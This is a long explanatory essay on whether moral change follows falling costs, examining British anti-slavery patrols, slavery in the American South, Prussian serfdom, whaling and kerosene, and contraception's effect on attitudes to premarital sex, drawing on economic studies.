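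The naval campaign survived, although critics objected to the deaths it caused. In 1848 William Hutt told the House of Commons that Britain was "pouring forth human blood like water" for an unattainable goal, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In March 1850 he moved to give up the treaties that kept the squadron in place, but the motion failed by 232 votes to 154, according to a contemporary report on Dickens Journals Online.

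In *The long campaign*, a paper summarised by Marginal Revolution, Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan study the votes on ending the patrols. They find that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main factor behind support for the patrols. But the 1850 vote is hard to interpret, because some members may have voted to save the government. The Spectator's *News of the Week* complained at the time that the prime minister, Lord John Russell, had turned it into a vote of confidence.

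Gwee and Tan also find that the patrols were at best modestly successful. The patrols freed about 150,000 people, but the trade collapsed only when Brazil, its largest remaining market, acted against it in 1850. Brazil acted partly because of pressure from the British navy, which had been seizing Brazilian slave ships and that year attacked them in Brazil's harbours. Eltis estimates that without Britain's naval, diplomatic and ideological pressure, slavers would have shipped about 290,000 more Africans.

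The treatment of those the navy rescued suggests that British law and opinion had turned firmly against owning people, but much less firmly against forcing them to work. Lester describes how British officials forced at least 8,000 of the rescued people into military service and bound others to unpaid work for up to fourteen years. Many later went to the Caribbean to relieve the labour shortage that emancipation had caused.

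### What a rich country could afford

Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, while its share of that trade and of world sugar production was still growing. Planters had no cheap substitute for slave labour, and those they tried after emancipation were less profitable. So societies do not always wait for the cost of reform to fall before they give up a profitable practice. Falling costs can explain at most the timing of abolition, which a temporary slump or the political convenience of the measure may have helped to decide.

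A sacrifice can, however, become easier to bear without becoming smaller. A loss of £100 a year hurts a household with £10,000 much less than one with £500. Britain was the world's leading industrial economy, and its growing income may have let voters tolerate expensive sugar and a costly navy for longer than voters in a poorer country would have. Brown points out that Britain's power also allowed it to force abolition on others. But we cannot tell from a single country how much its wealth mattered, and the British did not feel rich in 1833. The national debt was about 225 per cent of annual income, and Parliament expected compensation to require a 4 per cent rise in taxes for ten years.

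Growth also made slavery more valuable. Between 1785 and 1805 Britain's sugar consumption rose by 80 per cent and its cotton imports quadrupled. Cheaper British manufactures made it cheaper to buy captives on the African coast, and British credit and insurance helped finance the illegal trade that the navy was trying to stop. Until the American Civil War, slaves grew almost all the cotton on which Britain's largest industry depended.

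## Slavery in the American South and serfdom in Prussia

In a single country's history, such as Britain's, incomes, churches, parties and wars were all changing at once, so the effect of cost is hard to isolate. Comparing places that had most of these things in common but depended on forced labour to different degrees helps to separate it from the rest. The American South allows such a comparison. Between 1810 and 1860 slavery became less profitable in some southern counties and more profitable in others, while their white inhabitants lived under the same federal government and mostly chose between the same parties. If support for slavery fell mainly where its profits fell, a moral awakening across the whole region cannot explain the difference.

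### Cotton moves west

Masera and Rosenberg (2020) make this comparison in *Tell Me What You Grow, and I’ll Tell You What You Think* by following the movement of cotton, the South's main slave-grown crop. Cotton needs a great deal of work at two separate times of year, so it paid to own workers all year round. Settlers tripled the inhabited area of the South in these fifty years, and the best cotton land lay in the west. Older counties in the east kept their soil and climate, but their cotton now had to compete with cotton from better land. Wheat became the more sensible crop there, and it gave owners less reason to keep slaves.

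To measure what a county had lost, Masera and Rosenberg use soil and climate data to estimate how much cotton and how much wheat its land could grow, then divide the cotton figure by the wheat figure. This ratio stays fixed over time. A county's "land rank" in a census year is the total area of settled southern land with a ratio at least as high as its own. Suppose that in 1810 settlers occupied 100,000 square kilometres of land with a ratio at least as high as that of a certain county in Georgia, and that by 1860 they had settled another million square kilometres of such land. The county's land rank has risen from 0.1 million to 1.1 million square kilometres, although nothing on its own farms has changed. Because land rank rises only when people settle land elsewhere, a change in local opinion can hardly have caused the rise. The measure therefore helps avoid the mistake Williams made with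 the sugar islands, where he took an effect for a cause.

Masera and Rosenberg then compare each county with itself over time, allowing for region-wide changes and the county's distance from the North. The table shows the estimated effect of an increase of one million square kilometres, about the median county's increase between 1810 and 1860.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of the rise in land rank |
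|---|---|---|
| Enslaved share of the county's population | 29% | 11 to 15 points lower |
| Pro-slavery share of votes on slavery by the county's members of Congress | 72% | 15 points lower |
| Democratic share of the presidential vote (from 1828) | 55% | 12 points lower |

From 1840 to 1860 the median county's loss of advantage also cut its cotton production by about 70 per cent and raised its wheat production by about 40 per cent. But the enslaved share of the South's population barely fell, from 33.9 per cent in 1810 to 32.3 per cent in 1860. Changes in farming advantage account for the relocation of some 800,000 enslaved people, whom owners sold or forced to move.

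Slaveholders who left the older counties took their votes with them, but this explains only part of why those counties became less favourable to slavery. Masera and Rosenberg check this with figures for 1830 to 1840. For each million square kilometres of land rank, a county lost 164 slaveholding households with an average of 14 slaves each, or about 2,300 enslaved people. That is 72 per cent of the total fall of 3,188, so migration explains most of the relocation of slavery. But it removed only about 12 per cent of the electorate, while the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 36 points. Even if every slaveholder who left had voted Democratic, migration would explain only about a third of that fall. In elections for governor, where the Democratic share fell by 58 points, it would explain about a fifth.

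Most of the political change therefore came from somewhere else. The most obvious explanation is that voters who stayed changed their minds about whom to support. Some of the change may also have come from people without slaves moving in or out, whom the calculation leaves out, or from men who had not voted before, since there are signs that turnout rose in the declining cotton counties.

### Votes, newspapers and belief

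The votes in Congress are the most direct of these political measures, since they concerned slavery itself. Party support is a cruder measure, because southern Democrats took the pro-slavery side only about nine percentage points more often than southern Whigs between 1838 and 1860, and voters had other reasons to choose between the parties. Counties better suited to cotton also gave more support to secession in the votes of 1860–61, but those votes show only how counties differed at the time, not how they had changed.

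Masera and Rosenberg also collected 90,000 issues of 282 southern newspapers and counted words connected with slavery, such as "abolition" and "fugitive". An average issue contained about ten. They assume that a newspaper keeps its political line but writes more about a subject when local readers agree with that line. If so, pro-slavery papers should have written less about slavery where it was losing its economic advantage, and opposing papers should have written more. Both did. For a typical rise in land rank, pro-slavery papers used about 60 per cent fewer of these words. The frequency of unrelated words, such as "work" and "tax", did not change in this way.

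It is hard to say how much of this reflects moral belief. A count of words cannot distinguish praise from condemnation, and a newspaper may stop defending slavery because its readers have lost interest. Votes are also ambiguous, because most white voters owned no slaves but could still gain from slavery. In *Slavocracy* (2021), a later version of the study, Masera and Rosenberg favour an explanation based on patronage, in which the slave economy raised white labourers' incomes and its profits gave planters the means to control local politics. Their summary for a January 2021 seminar adds that wages fell where slavery became less profitable. A labourer who no longer depended on a planter could vote differently even if his moral view of slavery had not changed.

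The best sign of a change in attitudes is that the free black population grew by nearly 30 per cent more where land rank rose by a million square kilometres. Defenders of slavery saw free black people as a threat to the whole system, so this growth may mean that white hostility had weakened. But owners may simply have had less use for slaves and freed more of them.

The fall in profits lowered the cost of ending slavery mainly for planters' neighbours who had shared in its local proceeds. A planter in a declining county could still sell people to the cotton districts, so freeing them meant giving up a large sum of money. This may help explain why support for slavery weakened in these counties but no southern state abolished it before the Civil War.

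### From "necessary evil" to "positive good"

The defence of slavery broadly grew stronger as cotton made slavery more valuable, as we would expect if people's views follow their interests. *Reconstructing Racism* (Grynaviski and Munger, 2017) describes how the founders of the United States had generally treated slavery as a necessary evil, while later southerners defended it as an ideal. In February 1837 John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, told the Senate that slavery was "instead of an evil, a good, - a positive good". He argued that in every wealthy and civilised society one part of the community had lived on the labour of another.

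By then the South had much more to lose from ending slavery. The country had about 700,000 slaves in 1790 and over two million by 1830, according to an introduction to Calhoun's *Speech on Abolition Petitions*. In 1860 the South produced two billion pounds of cotton, which the textbook chapter *The Rise of “King” Cotton* puts at more than 60 per cent of all American exports. The motivated-belief model would predict that opinion hardened somewhat, since people who depend more on a practice gain more from believing it harmless.

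Yet the argument changed rather suddenly, decades after the cotton boom began. In 1831 Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia that terrified white southerners. At first, the revolt led Virginians to consider emancipation seriously. Thomas J. Randolph proposed that Virginia send all slaves born after 1840 to Africa, and according to Grynaviski and Munger, the plan had broad support in the state's newspapers and legislature and from its slave-owning governor. It failed after a long debate. Within five years, opponents of slavery had largely disappeared from southern politics, and a series of articles in the *Charleston Mercury* was arguing that Christianity required the enslavement of black people.

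Meanwhile, northern abolitionists had become much more active. In 1835 William Lloyd Garrison organised a mass mailing of anti-slavery literature to the South. Teaching American History's *Speech on Abolition Petitions* recounts that President Andrew Jackson, a slave owner, agreed that postmasters should not deliver it, and the abolitionists turned to petitioning Congress instead. Calhoun was answering those petitions. The sequence suggests backlash, in which people become more attached to a practice because someone threatens it.

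Backlash and profit are compatible explanations. An attack on slavery threatened far more wealth in 1835 than it would have in 1790, and the newspaper evidence suggests that demand for pro-slavery argument was greatest where cotton did best. The episode rules out the idea that beliefs simply track profits year by year. It also shows that moral criticism can temporarily push a society's professed beliefs in the wrong direction when the people being criticized have a great deal to lose.

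Whether those beliefs were sincere is a separate question. Grynaviski and Munger argue that racism protected slave owners' property rights and also let owners explain, to themselves as well as to others, how a good person could own slaves. Owners who only wanted to keep their property would have needed to justify slavery only to others.

### Did cheap cotton need slaves?

The cost of abolition depends greatly on whether one counts the owners' losses or everyone else's. Wright (2020), in *Tawney Lecture 2019*, argues that industry needed cheap cotton but that farmers could have supplied it without slavery. Sugar plantations required large investments and had conditions so deadly that free workers stayed away. But farmers could grow cotton efficiently on any scale, in places where free families would have settled anyway. The first American cotton growers used slaves because they already owned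 them and were looking for a more profitable crop than tobacco or indigo.

In *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States*, an essay for the magazine Behavioral Scientist, Wright suggests that if the new Constitution had abolished slavery in 1790, the cotton region might have become a land of family farms, like Ohio or Indiana. Under slavery, planters did little to attract free migrants or build railways, which left potential cotton land unused. Wright's best evidence is that after emancipation, railways and merchants moved into the south-east, white farmers there took up cotton, and by the 1880s the price of cotton in Liverpool had returned to its prewar level.

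Francis (2025), in *Did Slavery Impede the Growth of American Capitalism?*, disagrees, because farms in the former slave counties lost value relative to those in the free counties after abolition. If slavery had been holding the South back, they should have gained value. Francis follows some 2,200 counties from 1850 to 1900. Between 1860 and 1870, farm values per acre in the former slave counties fell by a little over half relative to the free counties, and in 1880 they were still down by more than a third. After that, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, except in places where many people had been slaves, where it lasted until the end of the century.

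Francis argues that free farmers did not want to live in the Deep South. Malaria was common, and an acre yielded about 12 bushels of maize, compared with 33 in the Midwest. Planters could grow cotton there because they could force people to stay. On this view, without captive workers to grow it at lower prices, American cotton might have lost out to Indian cotton after 1819.

The fall in farm values shows that landowners lost a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that the country as a whole did. Land is worth more to its owner when the people working it are unpaid, so part of the value landowners lost after 1865 must have gone to the freed people as pay or rest. War damage also accounts for some of the early fall. Wright's price evidence is also limited, because low cotton prices in the 1880s do not prove that free farmers could have produced as much in the 1820s.

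Both sides accept that slavery remained highly profitable to the owners, which is the most important point for the cost-first account. By 1860 nearly four million enslaved people had a market value of more than three billion dollars. If Wright is right, the rest of the world could have done without slave-grown cotton at a modest long-run cost, but this did not persuade those in power in the South to give up slavery. They left the Union to protect it, and it took the Emancipation Proclamation, a Union victory and a constitutional amendment to end it. Wright does suggest that slavery had come to seem less essential to northern and British business, which may have made abolition easier to accept there. Even so, the North fought an immensely costly war, at first to preserve the Union and later also to end slavery.

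### Attitudes after emancipation

Emancipation ended slave ownership, so it offers a partial test of whether beliefs disappear along with the incentives behind them. *The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) combined the 1860 census with surveys of more than 40,000 white southerners taken between 2006 and 2011. White people in counties where slaves had made up a larger share of the population were more likely to be Republicans, to oppose affirmative action and to express resentment or coldness towards black people. Differences in the present black population explained little of this, and migration between counties did not fully explain it. The results were stronger when Acharya and colleagues used each county's suitability for growing cotton to predict how common slavery had been.

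But some of the incentives continued after 1865. Emancipation raised black workers' wages and, for a while, gave black men the vote. White landowners still needed cheap labour and wanted to keep political control, so they encouraged racial violence and hostility, most of all where slavery had been widespread. Many of the old elite kept the power to do so. ProMarket's *American Slaveholders Lost Their Wealth but Kept Their Political Power* (2026) reports that former slaveholders kept winning elections and gained influence in office. Bellani, Hager and Maurer, in *Long Shadow of Slavery*, find that these lawmakers tended to oppose black education and voting rights.

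The effect of slavery on present attitudes is weakest in areas that adopted tractors early and so needed fewer black farm workers. This supports part of the cost-first account, because white landowners' hostility seems to have faded partly as tractors made them less dependent on cheap black labour, though early adopters may have differed in other ways. But the fading took generations. Acharya and colleagues also find that southern parents' racial attitudes correlate strongly with their children's, which suggests that families can pass on a belief long after it has stopped being useful. Votes in the declining cotton counties had shifted within a few decades, so people seem able to change what they support politically much faster than they change how they regard the people they have wronged.

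### Serfdom in Prussia

In nineteenth-century Prussia, by contrast, some who benefited from forced labour may have had a reason to end it themselves. The government announced the end of personal serfdom in 1807, after Napoleon defeated Prussia, but peasants took decades to free themselves from the labour they owed landlords. The pace varied by county, so economists can again compare counties under one national law.

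*Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labour Emancipation* (Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues, 2025) proposes that early industry gave Prussia's elite a financial reason to end serfdom. It is much harder for an overseer to tell whether a serf is using expensive equipment carefully than whether he is digging, and threats are a poor way to make people careful. Landowners who had invested in physical capital such as water mills would therefore earn more from it if their workers were free and had a reason to do the job well. Ashraf and colleagues compared Prussian counties with different amounts of early industry and found that the pattern of emancipation fits their theory.

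Mills and emancipation might be correlated for some other reason, such as a more enterprising local nobility. According to *Labor Emancipation* in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2025), a 2018 draft of the study addressed this by using the slope of the land to predict how many water mills a county had in 1819. Falling water drives mills, and landowners did not determine the slope. The method works only if slope did not affect emancipation in any other way, which is open to question because flat land also suits large grain estates, which had more use for serfs.

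The Prussian theory helps explain why machinery sometimes strengthened slavery instead. Some economists think slavery was most efficient in crops such as cotton and sugar, where owners could drive gangs of workers to greater effort, and least efficient in work that required care. A machine that processes more of a slave-grown crop, like the steam-powered sugar mills of Cuba, makes forced labour in the fields more valuable, while one that needs a careful operator makes forced labour less valuable. New technology can therefore raise or lower the cost of giving up forced labour, depending on the kind of work it creates.

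The Prussian mill owners stood to profit from emancipation, so acting morally may have brought them a net gain. Their example is good evidence that elites will give up a coercive institution when it pays them to do so, but it is no evidence that the mill owners had come to think serfdom wrong.

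## Whale oil, kerosene and the whaling ban

As with forced labour, new technology made whaling easier both to give up and to expand. Fossil fuels lit homes more cheaply than whale oil, but they later powered ships that could kill far more whales than before.

Only the first half of this history, in which kerosene replaced whale oil, is widely known. Early in the nineteenth century people burned whale oil in lamps, and candle-makers made their best candles from spermaceti, a wax from the sperm whale's head. By 1846 the United States had 735 whaling ships, four-fifths of the world's fleet. According to *How Capitalism Saved the Whales* (Robbins, 1992), the Canadian geologist Abraham Gesner then worked out how to distil kerosene, which was cheap and burned in existing lamps. Refined petroleum fell from 59 cents a gallon in 1865 to about 7 cents in 1895, when sperm oil still cost around 40. By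 1876 only 39 American whaling ships remained. Robbins concludes that Gesner, the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller and Thomas Edison, with his light bulb, "saved more whales than GreenPeace ever will", although all three wanted to make money.

The idea that petroleum would spare whales appeared as early as 1861, when the magazine Vanity Fair printed a cartoon of whales holding a ball to celebrate the discovery of oil in Pennsylvania. Advocates of cultured meat still use the example. In *Cultivated meat and moral argument*, for example, Hochschartner (2026) thinks that people must have been more willing to accept the moral case against whaling once they had kerosene.

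Kerosene came too late to have started the decline in whaling. Messinger and Trembath defend a version of the popular story in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, but they note that the sperm whale catch had already been falling for two decades by the 1860s. Coal gas had taken over much street lighting, and lard oil was selling nearly as well as sperm oil. According to The New Republic, only the wealthy still lit their homes with whale oil when petroleum reached the market.

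Kerosene could not replace whales in uses other than lighting. Corset-makers needed baleen, the flexible plates through which some whales filter their food. Its price rose from 32 cents a pound in 1870 to $5 around 1900, which kept some American whalers in business until manufacturers switched to spring steel.

Robbins also says that public concern for whales played no part in the decline. If so, the switch to kerosene was a change in practice with no change in moral belief, much like the replacement of horse-drawn carriages.

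### The hunt after kerosene

American whalers killed somewhat more than 350,000 whales in the nineteenth century. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that whalers worldwide killed nearly 2.9 million between 1900 and 1999, more than two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. The estimate includes 178,811 whales that Soviet fleets caught but never declared, which Ivashchenko traced through industry reports and interviews with former whalers and scientists. Rocha told *Scientific American* that the total is still a lower bound, because some whales escaped with fatal wounds.

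Sperm whales, the species that kerosene is supposed to have saved, did no better than other whale species. Crews on sailing ships killed about 300,000 of them between the early 1700s and the end of the 1800s. Twentieth-century whalers killed about another 300,000 by 1962, and about 300,000 more in the following ten years.

In the 2017 paper *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales*, the sociologist Richard York argues that companies generally use new technology to increase their profits, not to conserve resources, according to the website Resilience. York writes that the modern whaling fleet "could not exist without fossil fuels".

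*Modern Whaling* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997) explains how new technology made it possible to hunt blue, fin and sei whales. These species had been almost safe from men in rowing boats because they swam too fast and sank when they died. One blue whale, carrying three harpoons, towed three boats and a 340-ton steamer for fourteen hours and then escaped. In 1868 the Norwegian Svend Foyn successfully hunted such whales with a bow-mounted cannon on a small steamship, which fired a heavy harpoon with an explosive charge. A thick cable ran from the harpoon over the mast to a set of springs in the hold, which gave way when the whale pulled. A steam winch then kept the carcass from sinking. The ship needed a crew of six to twelve and usually returned to shore within a day, whereas American whaling voyages had lasted three or four years.

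Foyn's successors were selling inferior oil in a shrinking market, but they prospered because their costs were so low. The cost of acting morally is always relative to the harmful option, and here that option had become cheaper too. Suppose, using invented figures, that the oil from one whale sells for £100 and costs £90 to obtain. Whalers who stop hunting lose £10 per whale. If kerosene pushes the price down to £60, they lose nothing by stopping, and the hunt ends. But if a steamship and a cannon then cut the cost to £30 per whale, stopping means losing £30 per whale, three times as much as before kerosene arrived.

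New uses then pushed the price back up. Early in the twentieth century chemists learned to turn liquid oils into solid fats by hydrogenation, which made whale oil suitable for soap and margarine. Producers at first mixed it with other oils because they feared customers would object, but by the end of the 1920s the prejudice had largely gone. Between 1932 and 1936 whale oil made up 37 per cent of British margarine. The United States had plenty of butter, lard and vegetable oil, which is one reason its whaling industry never recovered.

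From 1925, factory ships could haul whole whales up a stern ramp and process them at sea, beyond the reach of the British officials who had tried to limit the catch around Britain's Antarctic islands. The Antarctic catch rose from 10,488 whales that year to 40,201 in 1931 and 46,039 in the 1937–38 season. After the Second World War, when cooking fats were scarce and whale oil prices rose again, even landlocked Austria announced plans to go whaling.

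In a footnote, Robbins acknowledges this revival but replies that whaling never again reached its 1850s level relative to population. At the 1850s rate, he says, the American market alone would have taken three times as many whales. But sailing crews could have supplied that market only if enough whales were within reach, and they were already making longer and longer voyages to find them. Kerosene probably gave sperm whales some decades of relief, but it didn't end whaling, because people still wanted whale products for other purposes and could now get them more cheaply.

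### Why the catch fell

The earliest limits on whaling had little to do with the whales' welfare. Norway banned whaling off its coasts in 1904, largely because fishermen wrongly believed that killing whales would drive away the herring. It lifted the ban within twenty years while bargaining with Britain for access to the Antarctic. In 1931 the huge catch flooded the whale oil market, and the Norwegian government kept its fleet at home for a season, partly out of fear for the whales and partly to deal with the glut.

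The main whaling countries set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946, chiefly to preserve whales for the industry. Any member could exempt itself from a rule by objecting to it. When the commission voted in 1954 to protect blue whales in part of the Antarctic, the Netherlands objected and the measure collapsed.

The commission also set a single Antarctic quota in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted as two fin whales or six sei whales. Whalers could fill a quota of 16,000 units with any mix of species. They hunted the most valuable species until it became scarce and then moved on to the next.

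The reported world catch peaked at 66,026 whales in 1961–62 (Schneider and Pearce, 2005, *Did regulation save the whales?*). After 1962, catches in the Antarctic stayed below the quota, so the rules can hardly have caused the decline in those years. Schneider and Pearce modelled catches from the early 1950s to the 1970s and found that they depended mainly on how many whales were left and how rich the whaling countries were. As incomes rose, people eventually wanted fewer whale products. The prices of vegetable and mineral oils mattered less, and regulation had very little effect.

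The result for income is hard to interpret. People in richer countries might have preferred other foods, or they might have become more concerned about whales. Incomes and environmental concern both rose over the same two decades, so it is hard to separate these explanations statistically. The result for whale numbers is easier to accept, since a ship that has to search longer for each whale spends more on fuel and wages. This evidence suggests that ending whaling came to mean losing little profit, mainly because whalers had already killed most of the whales worth hunting.

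In the 1960s, Soviet fleets killed most of the humpbacks around Australia and New Zealand to meet the targets in their five-year plans. Nobody needed the meat or oil, so a cheaper oil would not have stopped them.

Public campaigns against whaling grew in the 1970s. In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The United States passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act that year and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. The journalist Ed Conway has argued that bans like these forced industry to find replacements for sperm oil, which was still an important ingredient in lubricants for engines and machinery.

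Messinger and Trembath reply that the replacements came first. At a 1971 meeting of the lubricant industry, one specialist reported that substitutes already matched sperm oil in performance and price, and that most were in industrial use. Another speaker thought that few could match all of sperm oil's qualities. This evidence is enough to show that American legislators were not asking industry to do the impossible, but it doesn't show why companies had been working on substitutes. Gulf Oil had in 1939 patented a method that covered synthetic sperm oils, and the industry was slow to adopt them. If the industry acted around 1970 because whales were running out, the cost-first account gains some support, but if it acted because it expected a ban, the substitutes were a case of induced innovation.

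Expected bans could also increase whaling in the short run. York points out that whalers who had already paid for their ships had an extra incentive to catch as many whales as possible before new limits took effect.

### The vote of 1982

The commission needed a three-quarters majority to stop commercial whaling. Reuters reported that a proposal failed in 1981 by 16 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. Conservation groups had been encouraging countries with no whaling industry to join, and on 23 July 1982 a proposal from the Seychelles passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. It set a catch limit of zero for every commercially hunted stock from the 1985–86 season. According to a staff report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982), supporters preferred a zero limit because whalers would then need a three-quarters majority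 to reopen the hunt for any one stock.

EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* records that eight members still had whaling industries. Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil voted against the ban, and only Spain voted for it. The other supporters had little or no whaling left to lose. The old American whaling fleet had sent out its last ship in 1924, and Britain and the Netherlands had given up Antarctic whaling in the 1960s, when it was no longer profitable. Britain, the United States, France and Australia had each proposed ending or suspending commercial whaling. The Netherlands, whose objection had blocked the protection of blue whales in 1954, spoke in favour of the Seychelles' plan.

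At the meeting, the United States also secured separate rules for subsistence whaling, which protected the bowhead hunt of Alaska's native people. There were good moral reasons to treat that hunt differently, but it was also the only kind of whaling that Americans would have had to give up.

Much of this supports the cost-first account. Few countries voted against their own whalers, whereas the Sheffield cutlers had petitioned against a slave trade that bought their goods. The reported catch had also fallen to 14,810 by 1980. It was down to 706 by 1991, so nearly four-fifths of the fall from the peak came before the vote. (The figures come from different counts, so the proportion is rough.)

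But whaling still had some value to the countries that practised it. To win over hesitant members, the ban's supporters had to accept a three-year delay and a 1983 quota of about 12,000 whales. They could also draw on American law, under which a country that undermined the commission's rules would lose at least half its fishing allocation in American waters, and the president could block its fish exports to the United States. This threat made whaling more expensive for countries that valued those fisheries, which lowered the relative cost of stopping.

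Economic decline also doesn't explain why people who had no use for whales wanted to stop others from hunting them. Horse-drawn carriages declined too, but nobody campaigned for a worldwide ban on them. The demonstrators who marched at the 1981 meeting said whaling was cruel as well as a threat to the species. By 1993 Japan and Norway were arguing that some stocks could support a limited hunt, but Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand answered that whaling should never resume. Their objection no longer depended on whales being scarce, although their own citizens still gave up nothing by opposing the hunt.

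Hochschartner suggests that losing a use for whales made people more receptive to this argument. If so, the effect was very slow. The mass campaigns came about a century after kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, and in the meantime millions of people ate margarine made with whale oil.

Three countries still hunt whales commercially. Japan left the commission in 2019 and hunts in its own coastal waters. Norway objected to the ban and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. It now kills more than 500 minke whales a year despite falling demand, according to the campaign group EIA. Iceland left the commission, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempts it from the ban, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. RealClearBooks' *Whaling Upwards* (2025) puts the total commercial catch for 2022 in the high hundreds and says that most people who eat whale meat do so as a novelty.

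These are wealthy countries with plenty of other food, so they must earn very little from whaling. If a low financial cost of stopping were enough to produce moral condemnation, they should have been among the first to condemn it. They may instead see foreign pressure as a threat to a national tradition or to their right to manage their own waters. If so, giving up whaling would mean losing status and independence, though hardly any income.

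## Contraception and the morality of premarital sex

Slavery and whaling became unacceptable to societies that had once tolerated them, whereas premarital sex, which most people had condemned, became ordinary. The cost in this case was the risk of an unwanted pregnancy, and much of the fall in that risk seems to have come before most people changed their minds.

The table below shows American figures that Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner assembled in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (2014). The risk is the chance that an unmarried woman would become pregnant in a year of regular sex, given the contraceptive methods people were using. A woman counts as approving if she told pollsters that premarital sex was not wrong or only sometimes wrong.

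| Year | Yearly risk of pregnancy | Women who had had premarital sex by 19 | Women who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 72% | 6% | no figure |
| 1968 | 54% (1965–69) | about 40% | 15% |
| 1983 | 48% (1980–82) | 73% | 45% |
| 2002 | 28% | 75% | no figure |

In the years with figures for both, practice was well ahead of belief.

### Separating sex from its main risk

In *Uncoupling Cost and Benefit* (2023), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher says contraception had an "uncoupling" effect on sex and pregnancy. Sex between men and women used to carry a serious risk of pregnancy. Women bore most of that burden, and the norms of chastity applied mainly to them. Effective contraception let people have the intimacy of sex without accepting that risk. Danaher adds that the separation is incomplete, because contraceptives sometimes fail, infections remain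 a danger, and people still judge women more harshly than men.

Contraception made the traditional duty to abstain from premarital sex harder to keep, whereas a substitute for whale oil makes it easier to stop killing whales. In 1900, an unmarried woman who abstained gave up a sexual relationship but avoided a grave risk of pregnancy. Once contraception had reduced that risk, abstaining offered much less protection for the same sacrifice, so its relative cost rose. The prohibition also lost one of its main justifications. The cost-first account therefore predicts that people will abandon a moral belief in this case rather than adopt one.

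### Shame as a precaution

Before modern contraception, a birth outside marriage could ruin a woman and burden her community. An English statute of 1610 sent a woman to a house of correction for a year if her illegitimate child might need support from the parish. In eighteenth-century Ireland, some parishes paid women to carry abandoned babies secretly into a neighbouring parish, and one woman moved 27 in a year. Colonial courts in New England spent much of their time on premarital sex, which accounted for 69 per cent of all criminal cases in New Haven between 1710 and 1750.

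Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that parents, churches and states taught shame largely to prevent such births. In their model a teenage girl compares her enjoyment of sex with its expected cost. In simplified notation, she has sex if she values it at more than

l\* = r × (F + S − P)

Here r is the chance that a girl becomes pregnant during her teenage years, F is what she would lose in income and marriage prospects if she did, S is the shame she would then feel, and P is the relief from shame that comes from having friends who do the same. In the model, r is 45 per cent in 1900 and 20 per cent in 2000. These figures are lower than the yearly risks in the table because teenagers are sexually active for only a small part of the year. Suppose, for illustration, that F is 80, S is 20 and P is zero. The expected cost of sex is then 45 in 1900 and 20 in 2000. A girl who values sex at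 30 would abstain in 1900 but not in 2000, even with the same upbringing.

Parents care about their daughter's later standard of living, but instilling shame takes time, so they decide how much effort to put into it. Their effort helps her only if it changes her decision and she would otherwise have become pregnant. Both depend on r, the risk of pregnancy, because she would feel the shame only if she had a child, and so gives it less weight when a child is unlikely. The benefit of a little more effort is therefore proportional to r², which falls from about 0.20 to 0.04, so if nothing else changed, that benefit would fall to about a fifth of what it was.

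However, the falling risk also leaves more girls close to indifferent about premarital sex, so a little extra shame can change more decisions. In the simulation, the two effects cancel out until the 1980s, after which parents' efforts drop sharply.

An extended version of the model adds a church or state that wants fewer births outside marriage and can stigmatise the parents of unmarried mothers. The church or state too becomes more lenient as contraception improves, because each unit of stigma prevents fewer births. Real institutions did become more lenient. In 1968 the United States Supreme Court ruled that a state could not bar children from suing over a parent's death on the grounds that they were illegitimate, and several European countries soon began to give such children equal rights. In 1971 the German Protestant Church suggested that couples who intended to marry could decide about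 premarital sex for themselves.

### How well the model fits

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match American behaviour around 2000, so the model naturally gets close to the modern figure, with 64 per cent of girls having premarital sex. Its prediction for 1900, made by changing only the contraceptives to the worse ones of that time, is a better test. It predicts 26 per cent, or 17 per cent with the church and state included, but the true figure was 6 per cent. Better contraception can therefore account for much of the rise, though the model leaves out something that restrained people in 1900.

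The model is less convincing about belief. It assumes that the share of each generation that had premarital sex is also the share that approves of it. Society's approval then automatically lags behind practice, because the average includes older generations. Parents in the model also keep up their efforts until the 1980s, whereas actual approval tripled between 1968 and 1983. Most adults in 1983 had already been adults in 1968, so many people must have changed their minds.

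Even in the model, moral change explains less of the rise in premarital sex than lower risk does. Of the 38-point rise, 27 points come directly from lower risk and 11 from weaker shame. If parents had gone on instilling as much shame as in 1900, 53 per cent of girls would still have had premarital sex by the end of the period.

The model also predicts that better-off parents will instil more shame, because their daughters have more to lose. Yet *Cohort Changes in the Social Distribution of Tolerant Sexual Attitudes* (2016) finds that tolerance of premarital sex spread first among Americans of higher social status. This need not contradict the broader cost-first account, since richer people often got good contraceptives first. The rubber diaphragm, for example, was expensive and had to be fitted by a doctor.

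### Did the risk fall by itself?

Greenwood and Guner (2010) calculated the risk figures in *Social Change* by multiplying each method's failure rate by the share of people using it when they first had premarital sex. They had no usage data for 1900, so they assumed that 61 per cent used no contraception, as in the early 1960s. By 2002 that share was 21 per cent. The yearly failure rate of condoms also fell, from 45 per cent to 14.5 per cent.

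On these figures, if as few people had used contraception as in 1900, the methods of 2002 would have cut the risk only to about 57 per cent. Wider use of the old methods would have cut it only to about 59 per cent. The fall to 28 per cent required both, and wider use was partly a matter of attitudes. Greenwood and Guner acknowledge that people chose their method, so the series does not measure technology alone. An unmarried woman who feels ashamed of planning to have sex may be reluctant to see a doctor about contraception. If so, weaker shame would itself reduce the risk, and some of the fall in risk would be a result of moral change.

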